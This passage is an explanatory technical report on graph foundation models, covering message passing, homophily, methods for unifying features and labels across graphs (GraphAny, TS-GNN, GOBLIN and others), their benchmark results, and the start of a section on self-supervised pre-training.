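# Graph foundation models: how they are pre-trained, adapted and tested, and how far they can be trusted

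## Graphs, graph neural networks and what makes a model a foundation model

A graph foundation model is a neural network that developers train once on many graphs so that other people can apply it to new graphs or tasks with little or no further training. The idea comes from language modelling, where a single pre-trained model can translate, summarise, answer questions and do many other tasks. In *Towards Graph Foundation Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) offered what they describe as the first definition of the graph version. In *Graph Foundation Models*, Zhou, Li and Chen (2026) counted more than fifty papers in two years at the main machine-learning and database conferences. Researchers disagree about how much the models in those papers have in common.

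### Graphs and the tasks on them

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a payment network the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers; in a molecule they are atoms and bonds. The usual notation is $G = (V, E)$, with $V$ for the nodes and $E$ for the edges. The adjacency matrix $\mathbf{A}$ records the edges as a square table with one row and one column per node, where $\mathbf{A}_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins node $i$ to node $j$ and $0$ otherwise. Most graphs also carry node features, which are numbers describing each node, such as an account's age and balance. These go into a second matrix $\mathbf{X}$, one row per node. A graph of three nodes, in which the first has edges to the other two and each node carries a single number, looks like this:

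$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{X} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Tasks on graphs can be at the level of nodes, edges or whole graphs. In node property prediction, the model receives a graph with labels on some of its nodes and predicts the rest. The label may be a category (fraudulent or legitimate) or a number (the traffic speed on a stretch of road). Edge-level tasks concern pairs of nodes. The most common is link prediction, where the model predicts whether an edge is missing or likely to appear. In a graph of shoppers and products, likely new edges can be used as recommendations. Graph-level tasks predict a label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

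Tasks at the same level can be very different problems. Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, point out that finding fraudsters in a social network and finding accident-prone road segments are both node property prediction. Even a single social network can have different node-level tasks, such as finding fraudsters and finding users about to leave. Tasks at different levels also rely on different information. According to a survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), node tasks depend mostly on a node's surroundings, link tasks on things like shared neighbours and short paths, and whole-graph tasks on recurring substructures such as the rings in a molecule.

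### Message passing

The standard tool for all of these is the graph neural network, or GNN. It gives every node a vector of numbers, called its representation, and improves that vector over several rounds. At the start the representation is just the node's features. In each round the network gathers the vectors of a node's neighbours, boils them down to one vector, and combines the result with the node's own:

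$$\mathbf{m}_v = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{\mathbf{h}_u : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big), \qquad \mathbf{h}_v' = \text{UPDATE}(\mathbf{h}_v, \mathbf{m}_v)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_v$ is the current representation of node $v$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\mathbf{m}_v$ is the single vector that sums them up, and $\mathbf{h}_v'$ is the node's new representation. Architectures differ in how they fill in the two functions. A simple form of the graph convolutional network averages the node together with its neighbours, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights $\mathbf{W}$, and applies a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$:

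$$\mathbf{h}_v' = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}\ \frac{\mathbf{h}_v + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \mathbf{h}_u}{1 + |\mathcal{N}(v)|}\right)$$

Graph attention networks replace the plain average with a weighted one and learn the weights.

Without $\mathbf{W}$ and $\sigma$, each update on the three-node graph above is just an average. The first node has value 1 and its neighbours have values 3 and 5, so its new value is $(1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3$. Using the same old values, the second node averages 3 with 1 and becomes 2, and the third averages 5 with 1 and becomes 3. A second round gives roughly 2.67, 2.5 and 3. The second node's value now depends partly on the third's original value, though no edge joins them, because the first node's average included the third node's 5 in round one, and the second node averaged in that result in round two. In general, $k$ rounds carry information across $k$ edges.

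*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) explains that the aggregation ignores the order of the neighbours and that every node uses the same update. Because the update is shared, one trained network can run on a graph of any size or shape.

The example also shows a weakness called over-smoothing. The values began four apart, and after two rounds they lie within half a unit of each other. With more averaging, all three converge to 19/7, about 2.71, and the nodes become indistinguishable. According to Bahi, this is one reason why most successful networks use only two to four layers. Another limit applies at any depth. If every node has the same features and exactly two neighbours, every average is identical. A standard GNN therefore cannot tell two separate triangles from one ring of six nodes, which is a handicap for chemists interested in ring sizes.

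### Homophily and heterophily

Averaging a node with its neighbours helps when neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. The usual measure is the fraction of edges whose two ends carry the same label:

$$h = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(u,v) \in E} \mathbb{1}[y_u = y_v]$$

*Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists this ratio for many public datasets. The ratio is 0.81 for Cora, a citation network whose labels are research topics, which means that papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. It is 0.12 for Texas, a small graph of university web pages.

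Fraud is a standard example of heterophily, since fraudsters camouflage themselves by dealing with honest accounts. If a fraudulent account has a suspicion score of 9 and its two honest contacts score 1 and 2, averaging the three gives it a 4, which makes it look less suspicious. Yet the three financial graphs in the list by Yu and colleagues have homophily ratios of 0.37 (DGraph), 0.71 (Elliptic) and 0.97 (T-Finance). A graph can have a high ratio despite camouflage because almost all its accounts are honest. If 5 per cent of accounts are fraudulent and the edges fall at random, about 90 per cent of edges will still join accounts with the same label. When one class is rare, a single ratio for the whole graph therefore gives little information about how that class connects to the rest.

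Low homophily is not always harmful. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe "good heterophily", where unlike nodes connect in a consistent pattern that a network can learn. For example, if fraudsters always trade with one particular kind of shop, a network can learn to identify them from their neighbours. Mao and colleagues also report, from their earlier work, that a single GNN can do well on homophilous patterns or on heterophilous ones, but not on both. A model of one graph can be designed with this limit in mind, but the limit remains a difficulty for a model of many graphs, because the same weights have to smooth over differences between neighbours in some places and preserve them in others.

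### From one network per graph to pre-training

Until recently, teams normally trained a new GNN for every graph and every task. They collected labels, started from random weights, and ran hundreds or thousands of training passes. Zhou and colleagues describe how, if the task or the features changed, a team often had to redesign the model, collect new labels and start again. Searching for good settings takes more time than the final training run. When Platonov and colleagues tuned ordinary GNNs with 100 trials each, the search took from about an hour to more than seven days, depending on the graph and the architecture.

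The trained weights were of little use elsewhere, partly because datasets use different input features. Cora describes each paper by 1,433 keyword indicators, while PubMed, another citation network, uses 500 word-frequency scores. A first-layer weight matrix built for vectors of length 1,433 cannot multiply a vector of length 500. Even if the lengths matched, the same position could mean different things in different datasets. *Training Graph Foundation Models on The Web Graph* (Sato, 2026) gives the example of a first feature that records whether a paper contains the word "language" in one dataset and whether an atom is carbon in another.

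The alternative has two stages. First, developers pre-train an encoder, a network that turns any graph into node representations, on a large mixed collection. Then a user adapts it to the graph at hand. Yu and colleagues put both stages into symbols. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the first is

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}\big(\text{GE}(G_i; \theta)\big)$$

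where $\text{GE}$ is the graph encoder, $\theta$ its parameters and $G_1, \dots, G_n$ the graphs in the collection. In words: find the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the collection. The graphs need no labels, because the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ is self-supervised, meaning that it takes its answers from the data. One common method hides some node features and scores the network on how well it fills them in.

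The second stage keeps the resulting parameters $\hat{\theta}$ frozen and trains only a small adapter $f_\phi$ on the new graph's labels $Y$:

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}\big(f_{\phi}(\text{GE}(G; \hat{\theta})),\ Y\big)$$

This is called $K$-shot learning when there are $K$ labelled examples per class, and zero-shot learning when there are none. An adapter is practical because it may have so few parameters that a handful of labels is enough to fit them. Fine-tuning instead continues to adjust $\theta$ itself, while in-context learning changes no parameters and supplies the labelled examples as part of the input.

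### What "foundation model" means

Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, defining it as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as a common base for many others. They also meant the word as a warning that every model built on a flawed base inherits its flaws. They called the concentration on a few base models "homogenization".

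Liu and colleagues applied the definition to graphs with one small change. They defined a graph foundation model as one "expected to benefit" from pre-training on broad graph data and adaptable to a wide range of graph tasks. This definition is partly a statement of hope, which was reasonable in 2023. They also used "homogenization" in a different sense, to mean one model's ability to handle node, edge and whole-graph tasks. Wang and colleagues' definition is stricter, requiring large-scale pre-training across both domains and tasks, with emergent abilities as a result. Taken literally, it would exclude many of the models in their own survey, which has long chapters on models for a single task or field.

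Benchmarks of "graph foundation models" can cover rather different sets of models, depending on how they define the term. Yu and colleagues include only models that pre-train without labels, so they leave out OpenGraph, which needs labelled source data. Platonov and colleagues include OpenGraph in their comparison.

### Three scopes

Stating a model's intended scope clears up much of the confusion. The widest scope is any graph and many tasks. One recent attempt at this is Acacia, which Sato trained on links between web pages. It has 315 million parameters and does node classification, link prediction, clustering and graph generation without further training. It accepts features of any length and meaning, but it may not predict well on every graph it accepts. Sato's standard test graphs are three citation networks and one network of products that customers buy together.

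A narrower kind of model handles one task across domains. The models that Platonov and colleagues compare, for example, all predict node properties, whether the nodes are shoppers, roads or video streamers. The third kind handles many tasks within one domain. Mao and colleagues give the example of DiG, a chemistry model that covers a range of molecular problems.

A model can fit more than one of these categories. ULTRA fills in missing facts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as typed links between entities. Mao and colleagues class it as a one-task model because it works on knowledge graphs about very different subjects. Bahi counts transfer between knowledge graphs as success within a domain. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first uses "domain" for the subject matter and the second for the form of the data. Yu and colleagues call these topic and format. Two citation networks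 share a topic, for example, but may differ in format if one has a single type of node and the other has several.

### Is there one thing to build?

Platonov and colleagues object to the term "graph foundation model". They argue that text, images and audio are kinds of data, whereas a graph is a general way to represent many kinds of data. Road networks, molecules, gene regulation and social networks have little in common beyond nodes and edges, and people use them for different purposes. They conclude that the term is "not well-defined in itself" and ask authors to state the scope of any model they describe with it.

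Wang and colleagues argue for a single general programme, by analogy with language processing, where one pre-trained model replaced separate systems for separate tasks. They expect similar gains for graphs, with less need for labels and for methods hand-built for each field, and with knowledge carrying over from data-rich fields to data-poor ones. They say that some regularities recur across domains, including homophily and certain connection patterns, but they call a universal model that adapts smoothly to varied graph tasks a largely unsolved goal. Mao and colleagues, who describe graph foundation models as "already here" in their title, also concede that none transfers across all tasks and domains. They claim that suitable transferable units already exist for particular families.

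The objection is convincing as a criticism of the label "graph foundation model", because a claim that such a model beats ordinary GNNs cannot be checked unless it specifies the graphs and the task. It is less convincing as an argument that a general model is impossible, and Platonov and colleagues do not claim that it is. Tables are also a way of representing data, and Platonov and colleagues note that they pose the same problem, since every table has its own columns and its own target. They also note that several successful foundation models for tables now exist. Those models share a procedure for working out, from the examples supplied, how a new table's columns relate to its labels, more than they share a body of facts about the world.

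It is still an open question whether one model can serve all kinds of graphs and tasks. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a universal model is the most practical approach today, because pre-training on mismatched graphs can worsen results on the target graph (negative transfer). They recommend models for particular domains, with a shared core and specialised parts. Bahi reaches a similar conclusion, finding real successes where either the domain or the task stays fixed.

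Someone choosing a model needs to know its scope, which includes the fields it covers, whether the features must be text, whether it can predict numbers as well as classes, how many labels it needs, and how much of the graph it can take in at once. Despite its breadth, Acacia classifies each node from a neighbourhood of at most 128 nodes.

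## Giving graphs with different features and labels a common input

In the Cora graph, each paper has 1,433 word indicators as features and one of seven research topics as its label. In Tolokers, a graph of workers on a crowdsourcing platform, each worker has ten features and a label recording whether a project banned them. No feature or label in one graph corresponds to anything in the other. The 31 test graphs in *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) have between 7 and 8,710 features per node and between 2 and 70 classes.

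### The graph vocabulary argument

Language models avoid this problem because every text can be split into tokens from the same set. Mao and colleagues argue that progress on graphs depends on finding an equivalent "graph vocabulary" of basic units that carry over from one graph to another. This vocabulary can be a network that maps different graphs into one representation space, rather than a list of symbols. They consider such a space necessary for scaling, since data from other graphs helps only if the model can relate it to the graph it is working on.

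They set two requirements for the vocabulary. First, it must represent different things differently. In a row of four nodes without features, for example, the two end nodes have identical surroundings, so a plain GNN gives them identical vectors. It must then give the first and second nodes the same score as the fourth and second, although only the first and second are joined by an edge. Training on many graphs with such a vocabulary spreads this error to all of them. Second, the vocabulary must be able to represent things absent from the training data. ULTRA, the model for knowledge graphs, meets both requirements. It computes each entity's vector afresh for each question, which separates pairs that a plain GNN would confuse, and it represents a new type of relation by how that type interacts with others, so the relation's name does not matter.

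Mao and colleagues argued in 2024 that graph foundation models already existed, because of ULTRA and a few models like it. They also counted GraphGPT among the early successes, although its vocabulary has a separate ID for every node and it needs separate pre-training and fine-tuning for every dataset.

The argument explains ULTRA's success well but helps less with Cora and Tolokers. Most of the principles that Mao and colleagues derive concern structure, and knowledge graphs like those ULTRA handles typically have no node features. *Equivariance Everywhere All At Once* (Finkelshtein, Ceylan and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of features as part of the reason foundation models arrived earlier for knowledge graphs than for node classification. Other developers have since proposed structural vocabularies made of trees, but feature columns with unrelated meanings need a different kind of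 solution.

### Compressing features to a fixed size

The simplest remedy is to squeeze every feature matrix to the same width. Singular value decomposition (SVD) approximates the matrix by a product of three smaller ones,

$$\mathbf{X} \approx \mathbf{U}_k \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k \mathbf{V}_k^\top,$$

and the $k$ columns of $\mathbf{U}_k \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k$ become the new features. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting each column's mean. Its first component is the direction along which the nodes differ most. AnyGraph, GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGFM all use one of these methods, according to Platonov and colleagues, who object that the resulting spaces match in dimension but not in meaning.

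A small example shows the problem. Suppose that one graph contains four papers, with counts of the words "protein" and "galaxy", and another contains four bank accounts, with counts of incoming and outgoing transfers. PCA reduces each pair of columns to one:

| Paper (protein, galaxy) | First component | Account (in, out) | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 2.83 | 4, 4 | 2.83 |
| 3, 1 | 1.41 | 3, 3 | 1.41 |
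| 1, 3 | −1.41 | 1, 1 | −1.41 |
| 0, 4 | −2.83 | 0, 0 | −2.83 |

For the papers, the component lies along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and measures biology against astronomy. For the accounts, it lies along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and measures overall activity. A network that receives only the components therefore cannot distinguish a pure biology paper from a very busy account.

The sign is also arbitrary. The direction $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ captures just as much of the variation among the papers, and software may return either one. If it returns the opposite direction for a second citation graph, a network trained to label positive values as biology will misclassify every paper in that graph. A fixed rule for choosing signs would make the output repeatable, but the columns would still differ in meaning between graphs.

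Compression can also discard useful information, because it chooses components by how much variation they capture and ignores the labels. A column that is almost always zero, such as a flag for disputed payments, contributes little variation even if it is the best sign of fraud. Graphs with few features have the opposite problem. Tolokers yields at most ten components, so a model that takes fifty needs padding for the rest. Some developers try to compensate by learning tokens for each domain or routing each graph to a specialised network.

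### Describing everything in text

Text descriptions give different graphs a common space in which the meanings of their features match. *One for All* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes every node and edge briefly in a standard format. An atom's description gives its element, atomic number and chirality, and a paper's gives its title and abstract. A language model turns each description into a vector of fixed length, and a single GNN takes these vectors as input. Liu and colleagues trained the GNN jointly on nine datasets: three citation networks, a network of Wikipedia pages, two knowledge graphs and three collections of molecules.

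The model also puts the different tasks in a common form. It adds an extra node with a text description of the task and connects it to the nodes the task concerns: a single node, the two ends of a possible edge, or all the nodes of a molecule. Message passing then gathers the relevant information at the extra node.

One for All keeps the language model frozen and trains the GNN on labels. *UniGraph* (He, Sui and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a language model (DeBERTa-base) and a graph attention network together, without labels. Some words in each node's text are hidden, and the two networks learn to restore them with help from the texts of neighbouring nodes. He, Sui and colleagues also object that One for All trains on its target graphs, whereas they want a model that can be applied to text-attributed graphs it has not been trained on. They tested UniGraph on 11 datasets from five domains,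 writing descriptions for molecules, which have no natural text.

Text is a natural choice of common input for citation networks and product catalogues with good descriptions, but it is weak at representing numbers. Many graphs in industry have columns such as prices, counts and category codes. Platonov and colleagues argue that language models cannot process these effectively and that they are too valuable to discard. For example, a text encoder may not place the vector for "balance: 1,204" sensibly between those for "balance: 1,100" and "balance: 1,300". Mao and colleagues say only that converting every feature to text is inconvenient for some data. They also suspect that joint training on a fixed set of graphs limits One for All on unseen tasks and domains.

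### Dropping the features, or learning a new input layer

Xia, Kao and Huang (2024) avoid the problem in *OpenGraph* by building the input from the edges. They start from a smoothed adjacency matrix, in which nodes a few steps apart can also have non-zero entries, and compress it to a fixed width with an SVD-based projection. The model performed poorly when they removed the smoothing and gave the tokenizer an identity matrix, which contains no information about the edges. They also criticise projections that use only each node's number of direct links, because these miss finer patterns.

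OpenGraph still uses features indirectly. Platonov and colleagues explain that it adds artificial edges between nodes with similar feature vectors and then discards the vectors. The resulting graph shows that two accounts are similar, but not whether both are new or both are old. In their tests, OpenGraph correctly classified 9.9 per cent of nodes on hm-categories, a graph of fashion products, while tuned GNNs reached between 63 and 73 per cent. The gap cannot be attributed to the missing features alone, because the models differ in many other ways.

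GraphFM keeps all the features and learns a small input layer for each new graph. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Graph Foundation Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), its developers pre-trained a shared core on more than a hundred graph datasets. The core condenses a graph of any size into a fixed number of vectors, and adaptation updates only small, dataset-specific parts. The input layer can learn from the new graph's labels how to use each feature.

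This approach requires training for every new graph, which rules out in-context learning. Even a "small" layer can have far more weights than there are labels to train it. A plain linear layer from Cora's 1,433 features to a width of 128 has 183,424 weights, while the standard split of Cora provides 140 labelled papers.

### GraphAny: solving for the input layer

GraphAny, the model of Zhao and colleagues, also fits a new layer to each graph, but it does so with a formula and no gradient descent. It begins by passing the features through a fixed graph filter, for example by averaging over neighbours, which gives a matrix $\mathbf{F}$ with one row per node. It then looks for the weights $\mathbf{W}$ that best map the rows of the labelled nodes, $\mathbf{F}_L$, to their labels $\mathbf{Y}_L$, written as a table with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

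$$\mathbf{W}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{W}} \|\mathbf{F}_L \mathbf{W} - \mathbf{Y}_L\|^2 = \mathbf{F}_L^{+}\mathbf{Y}_L, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{Y}} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{F}_L^{+}\mathbf{Y}_L$$

This is ordinary least squares, and $\mathbf{F}_L^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that are not square. The method works with any number of features and classes because the matrix dimensions always match. For $N$ nodes and $c$ classes, $\hat{\mathbf{Y}}$ is an $N \times c$ table of scores.

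The order of the columns has no effect. Suppose that two labelled nodes have filtered features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and belong to classes 1 and 2. An unlabelled node with features $(0.8, 0.3)$ then gets scores of 0.8 for class 1 and 0.3 for class 2. If someone swaps the two feature columns everywhere, the solution $\mathbf{W}^*$ swaps its rows to match, and the scores stay the same. Zhao and colleagues prove this for every reordering. If $\mathbf{P}$ is a permutation matrix, then

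$$\mathbf{F}\mathbf{P}\,(\mathbf{F}_L\mathbf{P})^{+}\mathbf{Y}_L = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{F}_L^{+}\mathbf{Y}_L = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{F}_L^{+}\mathbf{Y}_L .$$

The proof requires only that $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^\top = \mathbf{I}$, which also holds for a matrix that flips signs, so the arbitrary signs in PCA cause no problem here.

GraphAny computes five such predictions, with five filters. Writing $\bar{\mathbf{A}}$ for the adjacency matrix with each row scaled to sum to 1, they are

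$$\mathbf{X}, \quad \bar{\mathbf{A}}\mathbf{X}, \quad \bar{\mathbf{A}}^2\mathbf{X}, \quad (\mathbf{I}-\bar{\mathbf{A}})\mathbf{X}, \quad (\mathbf{I}-\bar{\mathbf{A}})^2\mathbf{X}.$$

The first does not use the edges, the next two average over one and two steps, and the last two measure how a node differs from its surroundings. For example, if a graph has three nodes with values 1, 3 and 5, and the first is linked to each of the others, $\bar{\mathbf{A}}\mathbf{X}$ gives 4, 1 and 1, and $(\mathbf{I}-\bar{\mathbf{A}})\mathbf{X}$ gives −3, 2 and 4. Averages suit homophilous graphs, while differences may suit heterophilous ones. Mao and colleagues similarly recommended a network with separate filters for the two kinds of pattern.

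### What GraphAny learns, and how well it transfers

GraphAny learns in advance only how to mix the five predictions. For each node $u$ it forms a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_u^{(i)} \hat{\mathbf{y}}_u^{(i)}$, with weights $\alpha_u^{(i)}$ computed by a small neural network. The network's input is the distances between the five predictions for the node, rather than the features or labels themselves, and these distances stay the same however the features or classes are ordered. They also carry information about the node's neighbourhood. For example, if the predictions from the averaging filters agree with each other and those from the difference filters do not, the neighbourhood may be homophilous.

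Raw distances shrink as the number of classes grows, so a network trained on Cora's seven classes would misread them on a graph with 70. Zhao and colleagues therefore convert them into proportions,

$$p_u(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}_u^{(i)} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_u^{(j)}\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\!\big(-\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}_u^{(i)} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_u^{(k)}\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)},$$

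and choose $\sigma$ separately for each node and prediction so that the proportions always have the same entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Without this step, accuracy on new graphs fell as training went on.

In the best-known experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the mixing network on 120 labelled pages from Wisconsin, a small graph of university web pages, and applied it to 30 other graphs. Its accuracy averaged 67.3 per cent over all 31 graphs, compared with 66.6 for a graph convolutional network trained separately on each graph and 64.4 for the best single filter. They call the setting "fully inductive", and later authors call it zero-shot. But GraphAny needs labelled nodes on the new graph, from 40 on one test graph to more than 150,000 on another, so in this report's terminology it is in-context learning.

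The results vary widely between graphs. GraphAny beats the plain convolutional network by 19 to 35 points on Wisconsin, Cornell, Texas and Roman Empire, heterophilous graphs on which the convolutional network does badly. On the other 27 graphs, the convolutional network is ahead by about three points on average. On the large Arxiv citation network, the convolutional network scores 71.7 per cent and GraphAny 57.8. ACM-GCN, a network designed for both kinds of graph, beats GraphAny by one to two points on the 27 graphs small enough for it to run on. However, Zhao and colleagues spent 672 GPU hours tuning the ACM family and four on GraphAny.

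According to the paper's appendix, training gave GraphAny's two difference filters so little weight that Zhao and colleagues excluded them from the final mixture to speed up learning. Much of GraphAny's advantage on heterophilous graphs may therefore come from the filter that ignores edges. On Wisconsin, that filter alone scores 80 per cent, against 71.8 for the full model.

### TS-GNN: building the symmetries into every layer

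GraphAny can only reweight linear predictions. Finkelshtein and colleagues asked what a general network would look like if it had to respect the same symmetries throughout. They require three:

- Reordering the nodes must reorder the predictions in the same way (node equivariance).
- Reordering the classes must reorder the predicted classes in the same way (label equivariance).
- Reordering the features must change nothing (feature invariance).

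In symbols, a model $f$ must satisfy

$$f(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q},\ \mathbf{P}\mathbf{Y}\mathbf{R},\ \mathbf{P}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{P}^\top) = \mathbf{P}\, f(\mathbf{X}, \mathbf{Y}, \mathbf{A})\, \mathbf{R}$$

for all permutations $\mathbf{P}$ of the nodes, $\mathbf{Q}$ of the features and $\mathbf{R}$ of the classes. The known labels $\mathbf{Y}$ are part of the input, with blanks for the unlabelled nodes, and the model fills in the blanks. An ordinary GNN satisfies only the node condition.

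Finkelshtein and colleagues worked out every linear layer that treats nodes, features and classes even-handedly, and turned the result into a recipe that converts an existing GNN into a "triple-symmetry" one, or TS-GNN. Each layer keeps one representation for the features and one for the labels. Leaving out the learned weights, the update of the labels at node $v$ has the form

$$\mathbf{Y}_v' = \psi(\mathbf{Y}_v) + \psi(\mathbf{Y}_v \mathbf{1}_{C,C}) + \psi(\mathbf{X}_v \mathbf{1}_{F,C}) + \psi(\mathbf{X}_v \mathbf{T}_F),$$

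where $\psi$ combines a node's values with those of its neighbours, as in any GNN. Multiplying by a matrix of ones, $\mathbf{1}_{C,C}$ or $\mathbf{1}_{F,C}$, adds up all the classes or all the features and copies the total to every class. The weights never refer to a particular column, so the same ones work for 10 features or 1,433.

Adding up all the features is safe but crude, because it reduces a paper's whole vocabulary to a few totals. The last term corrects for this with a matrix $\mathbf{T}_F$ that carries information from individual features to individual classes. This matrix is the least-squares solution for predicting labels from neighbour-averaged features, much as in GraphAny.

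Finkelshtein and colleagues also prove that networks built from their layers can approximate any continuous function with the three symmetries, except on a small set of inputs. The theorem applies to sets of items without edges, and it guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a few graphs will find them.

In the experiments, TS-GNN performed about as well as the alternatives. After training on Cora alone, two versions of it averaged 65.8 and 65.6 per cent on 28 other graphs. GraphAny scored 65.6, and the two ordinary GNNs, trained from scratch on each graph, scored 65.5 and 65.6. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs.

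A second experiment tested whether training on more graphs helps. As the number of training graphs rose from one to nine, the average accuracy of TS-GNN on 20 held-out graphs rose from 67.2 to 68.6 per cent, while GraphAny's stayed flat. Finkelshtein and colleagues call this the first empirical indication that a graph foundation model improves with more training data. The results for individual graphs weaken that claim. Wisconsin gained 19.7 points and Cornell 5.9, while the other 18 graphs gained less than a tenth of a point on average. Wisconsin and Cornell both contain university web pages and have the same number of features and classes as Texas, which joined the training set when it grew from one graph to three.

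TS-GNN did far worse when Platonov and colleagues tested it on industrial data against tuned baselines. It classified 20 per cent of nodes correctly on hm-categories, compared with 63 per cent for the weakest tuned GNN. The symmetries allow a model to accept any columns but do not ensure that it uses them well.

### The criticism that the architecture is fixed

Gutteridge, Bronstein and Dong (2026) point out in *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize over Architecture?* that GraphAny and TS-GNN, both of which Bronstein co-authored, can only use information from at most two steps away. A team that trains a GNN from scratch can choose how many layers it has, and therefore how far information travels, but in a pre-trained model that choice has already been made.

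They measure this with a quantity called range, the average distance from which a node draws its information. For a filter $\mathbf{S}$, where $\mathbf{S}_{uv}$ is the weight that node $u$ gives to node $v$ and $d(u,v)$ is the number of steps between them,

$$\rho_u = \frac{\sum_{v} |\mathbf{S}_{uv}|\, d(u,v)}{\sum_{v} |\mathbf{S}_{uv}|}.$$

The filter that ignores edges has range 0, the one that averages over neighbours has range 1, and the one-step difference filter has range 0.5 because it puts equal weight on the node and its neighbours. GraphAny's two remaining filters and a two-layer TS-GNN cannot have a range above 2. The calculation treats the fitted weights $\mathbf{W}$ as constants, although they also depend on distant labelled nodes.

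To test the consequences, Gutteridge and colleagues built an artificial task on a random graph of 1,000 nodes. Each node holds a random number, and its label is the sign of the sum of the numbers at nodes about $k$ steps away. GraphAny's accuracy fell almost to chance once $k$ exceeded 1. Adding filters that average over three and four steps did not help. Filters that pick out nodes exactly two, three or four steps away helped at those distances, but not beyond.

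On 25 standard benchmarks, the four enlarged sets of filters lowered GraphAny's average accuracy by 3.0 to 5.3 points. This suggests that simply adding more filters to a fixed list is not a solution.

GOBLIN, the proposed remedy, chooses its filters separately for each new graph. It draws on two adjustable families of filters. One concentrates on nodes around a chosen distance, and the other spreads information outwards like heat. To test a candidate filter, GOBLIN fits a linear predictor on some of the labelled nodes and scores it on the rest. After 25 trials it keeps four filters that score well and differ from one another, and a small pre-trained network mixes their predictions.

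GOBLIN exceeded 90 per cent on the artificial task at every distance from one to eight. This is unsurprising, because the formula that generates the labels belongs to GOBLIN's first family of filters. On the 25 real-graph benchmarks, which are more informative, GOBLIN averaged 68.0 per cent, compared with 66.2 for TS-GNN and 65.8 for GraphAny. A few graphs account for most of this lead, and on WikiCS GOBLIN trails both by more than ten points.

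On four city road networks, where the task requires information from up to 16 steps away, GOBLIN averaged 23.5 per cent, GraphAny 18.5 and TS-GNN 17.4. Ordinary two-layer GNNs reached 21.1 at best, and Gutteridge and colleagues note that deeper networks would score considerably higher than all of these. They do not present GOBLIN as a leading method. It is slower than GraphAny on a new graph, and mixtures of linear predictors are too simple for many tasks. Their criticism is still sound, because most of the usual benchmarks need only short-range information, so good averages on them do not show that a model will work on problems that depend on distant nodes.

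### Labels, and whether the model can predict numbers

A class number has no meaning outside its own graph, so a network with seven fixed outputs cannot classify nodes in a graph with two classes or with seven different ones. OpenGraph and AnyGraph avoid this problem by turning classification into link prediction. They add one artificial node for each class and predict which of these an unlabelled node is most likely to link to. This works for any number of classes but, as Platonov and colleagues point out, not for regression. A price or a traffic speed can take any value, so no finite set of nodes can represent all the possible answers.

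One for All also adds a node for each class, with a text description as its feature. If the class is a research field, the description might be a sentence on what the field covers. The description can replace labelled examples, so the model can attempt classes for which it has no labelled nodes. The method needs labels that words can describe, and Liu and colleagues designed it only for classification. UniGraph passes its graph representations to a large language model, which writes the answer.

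GraphFM trains a new input layer and a new output layer for each graph. The output layer could produce numbers as easily as classes, but only after training.

Models with permutation-equivariant outputs, such as GraphAny and TS-GNN, need neither descriptions nor training on the new graph. They do need labelled examples of every class, because they have no other information about what a class is. The least-squares formula works equally well for regression, where $\mathbf{Y}_L$ might hold prices, and Finkelshtein and colleagues designed TS-GNN for both classification and regression. They tested it only on classification, explaining that the main graph-learning libraries contained no benchmark for node regression. Six of the ten datasets that Platonov and colleagues use are regression tasks, but they report no results for OpenGraph, AnyGraph or TS-GNN on those six.

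## Pre-training on collections of real graphs

Once graphs share an input format, developers can train one encoder on all of them. Labels are scarce, and a class in one graph usually has no counterpart in another, so most developers choose self-supervised objectives. The three common ones are predicting hidden edges, matching two altered views of the same node or graph, and filling in hidden features.

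### Three objectives that need no labels

In edge prediction, the developer hides some edges and asks the encoder to tell them from pairs of nodes that have no edge. For a node $i$ with a true neighbour $j$ and a non-neighbour $k$, a simple loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}} = -\log \sigma(\mathbf{h}_i^\top \mathbf{h}_j) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(\mathbf{h}_i^\top \mathbf{h}_k)\big),$$

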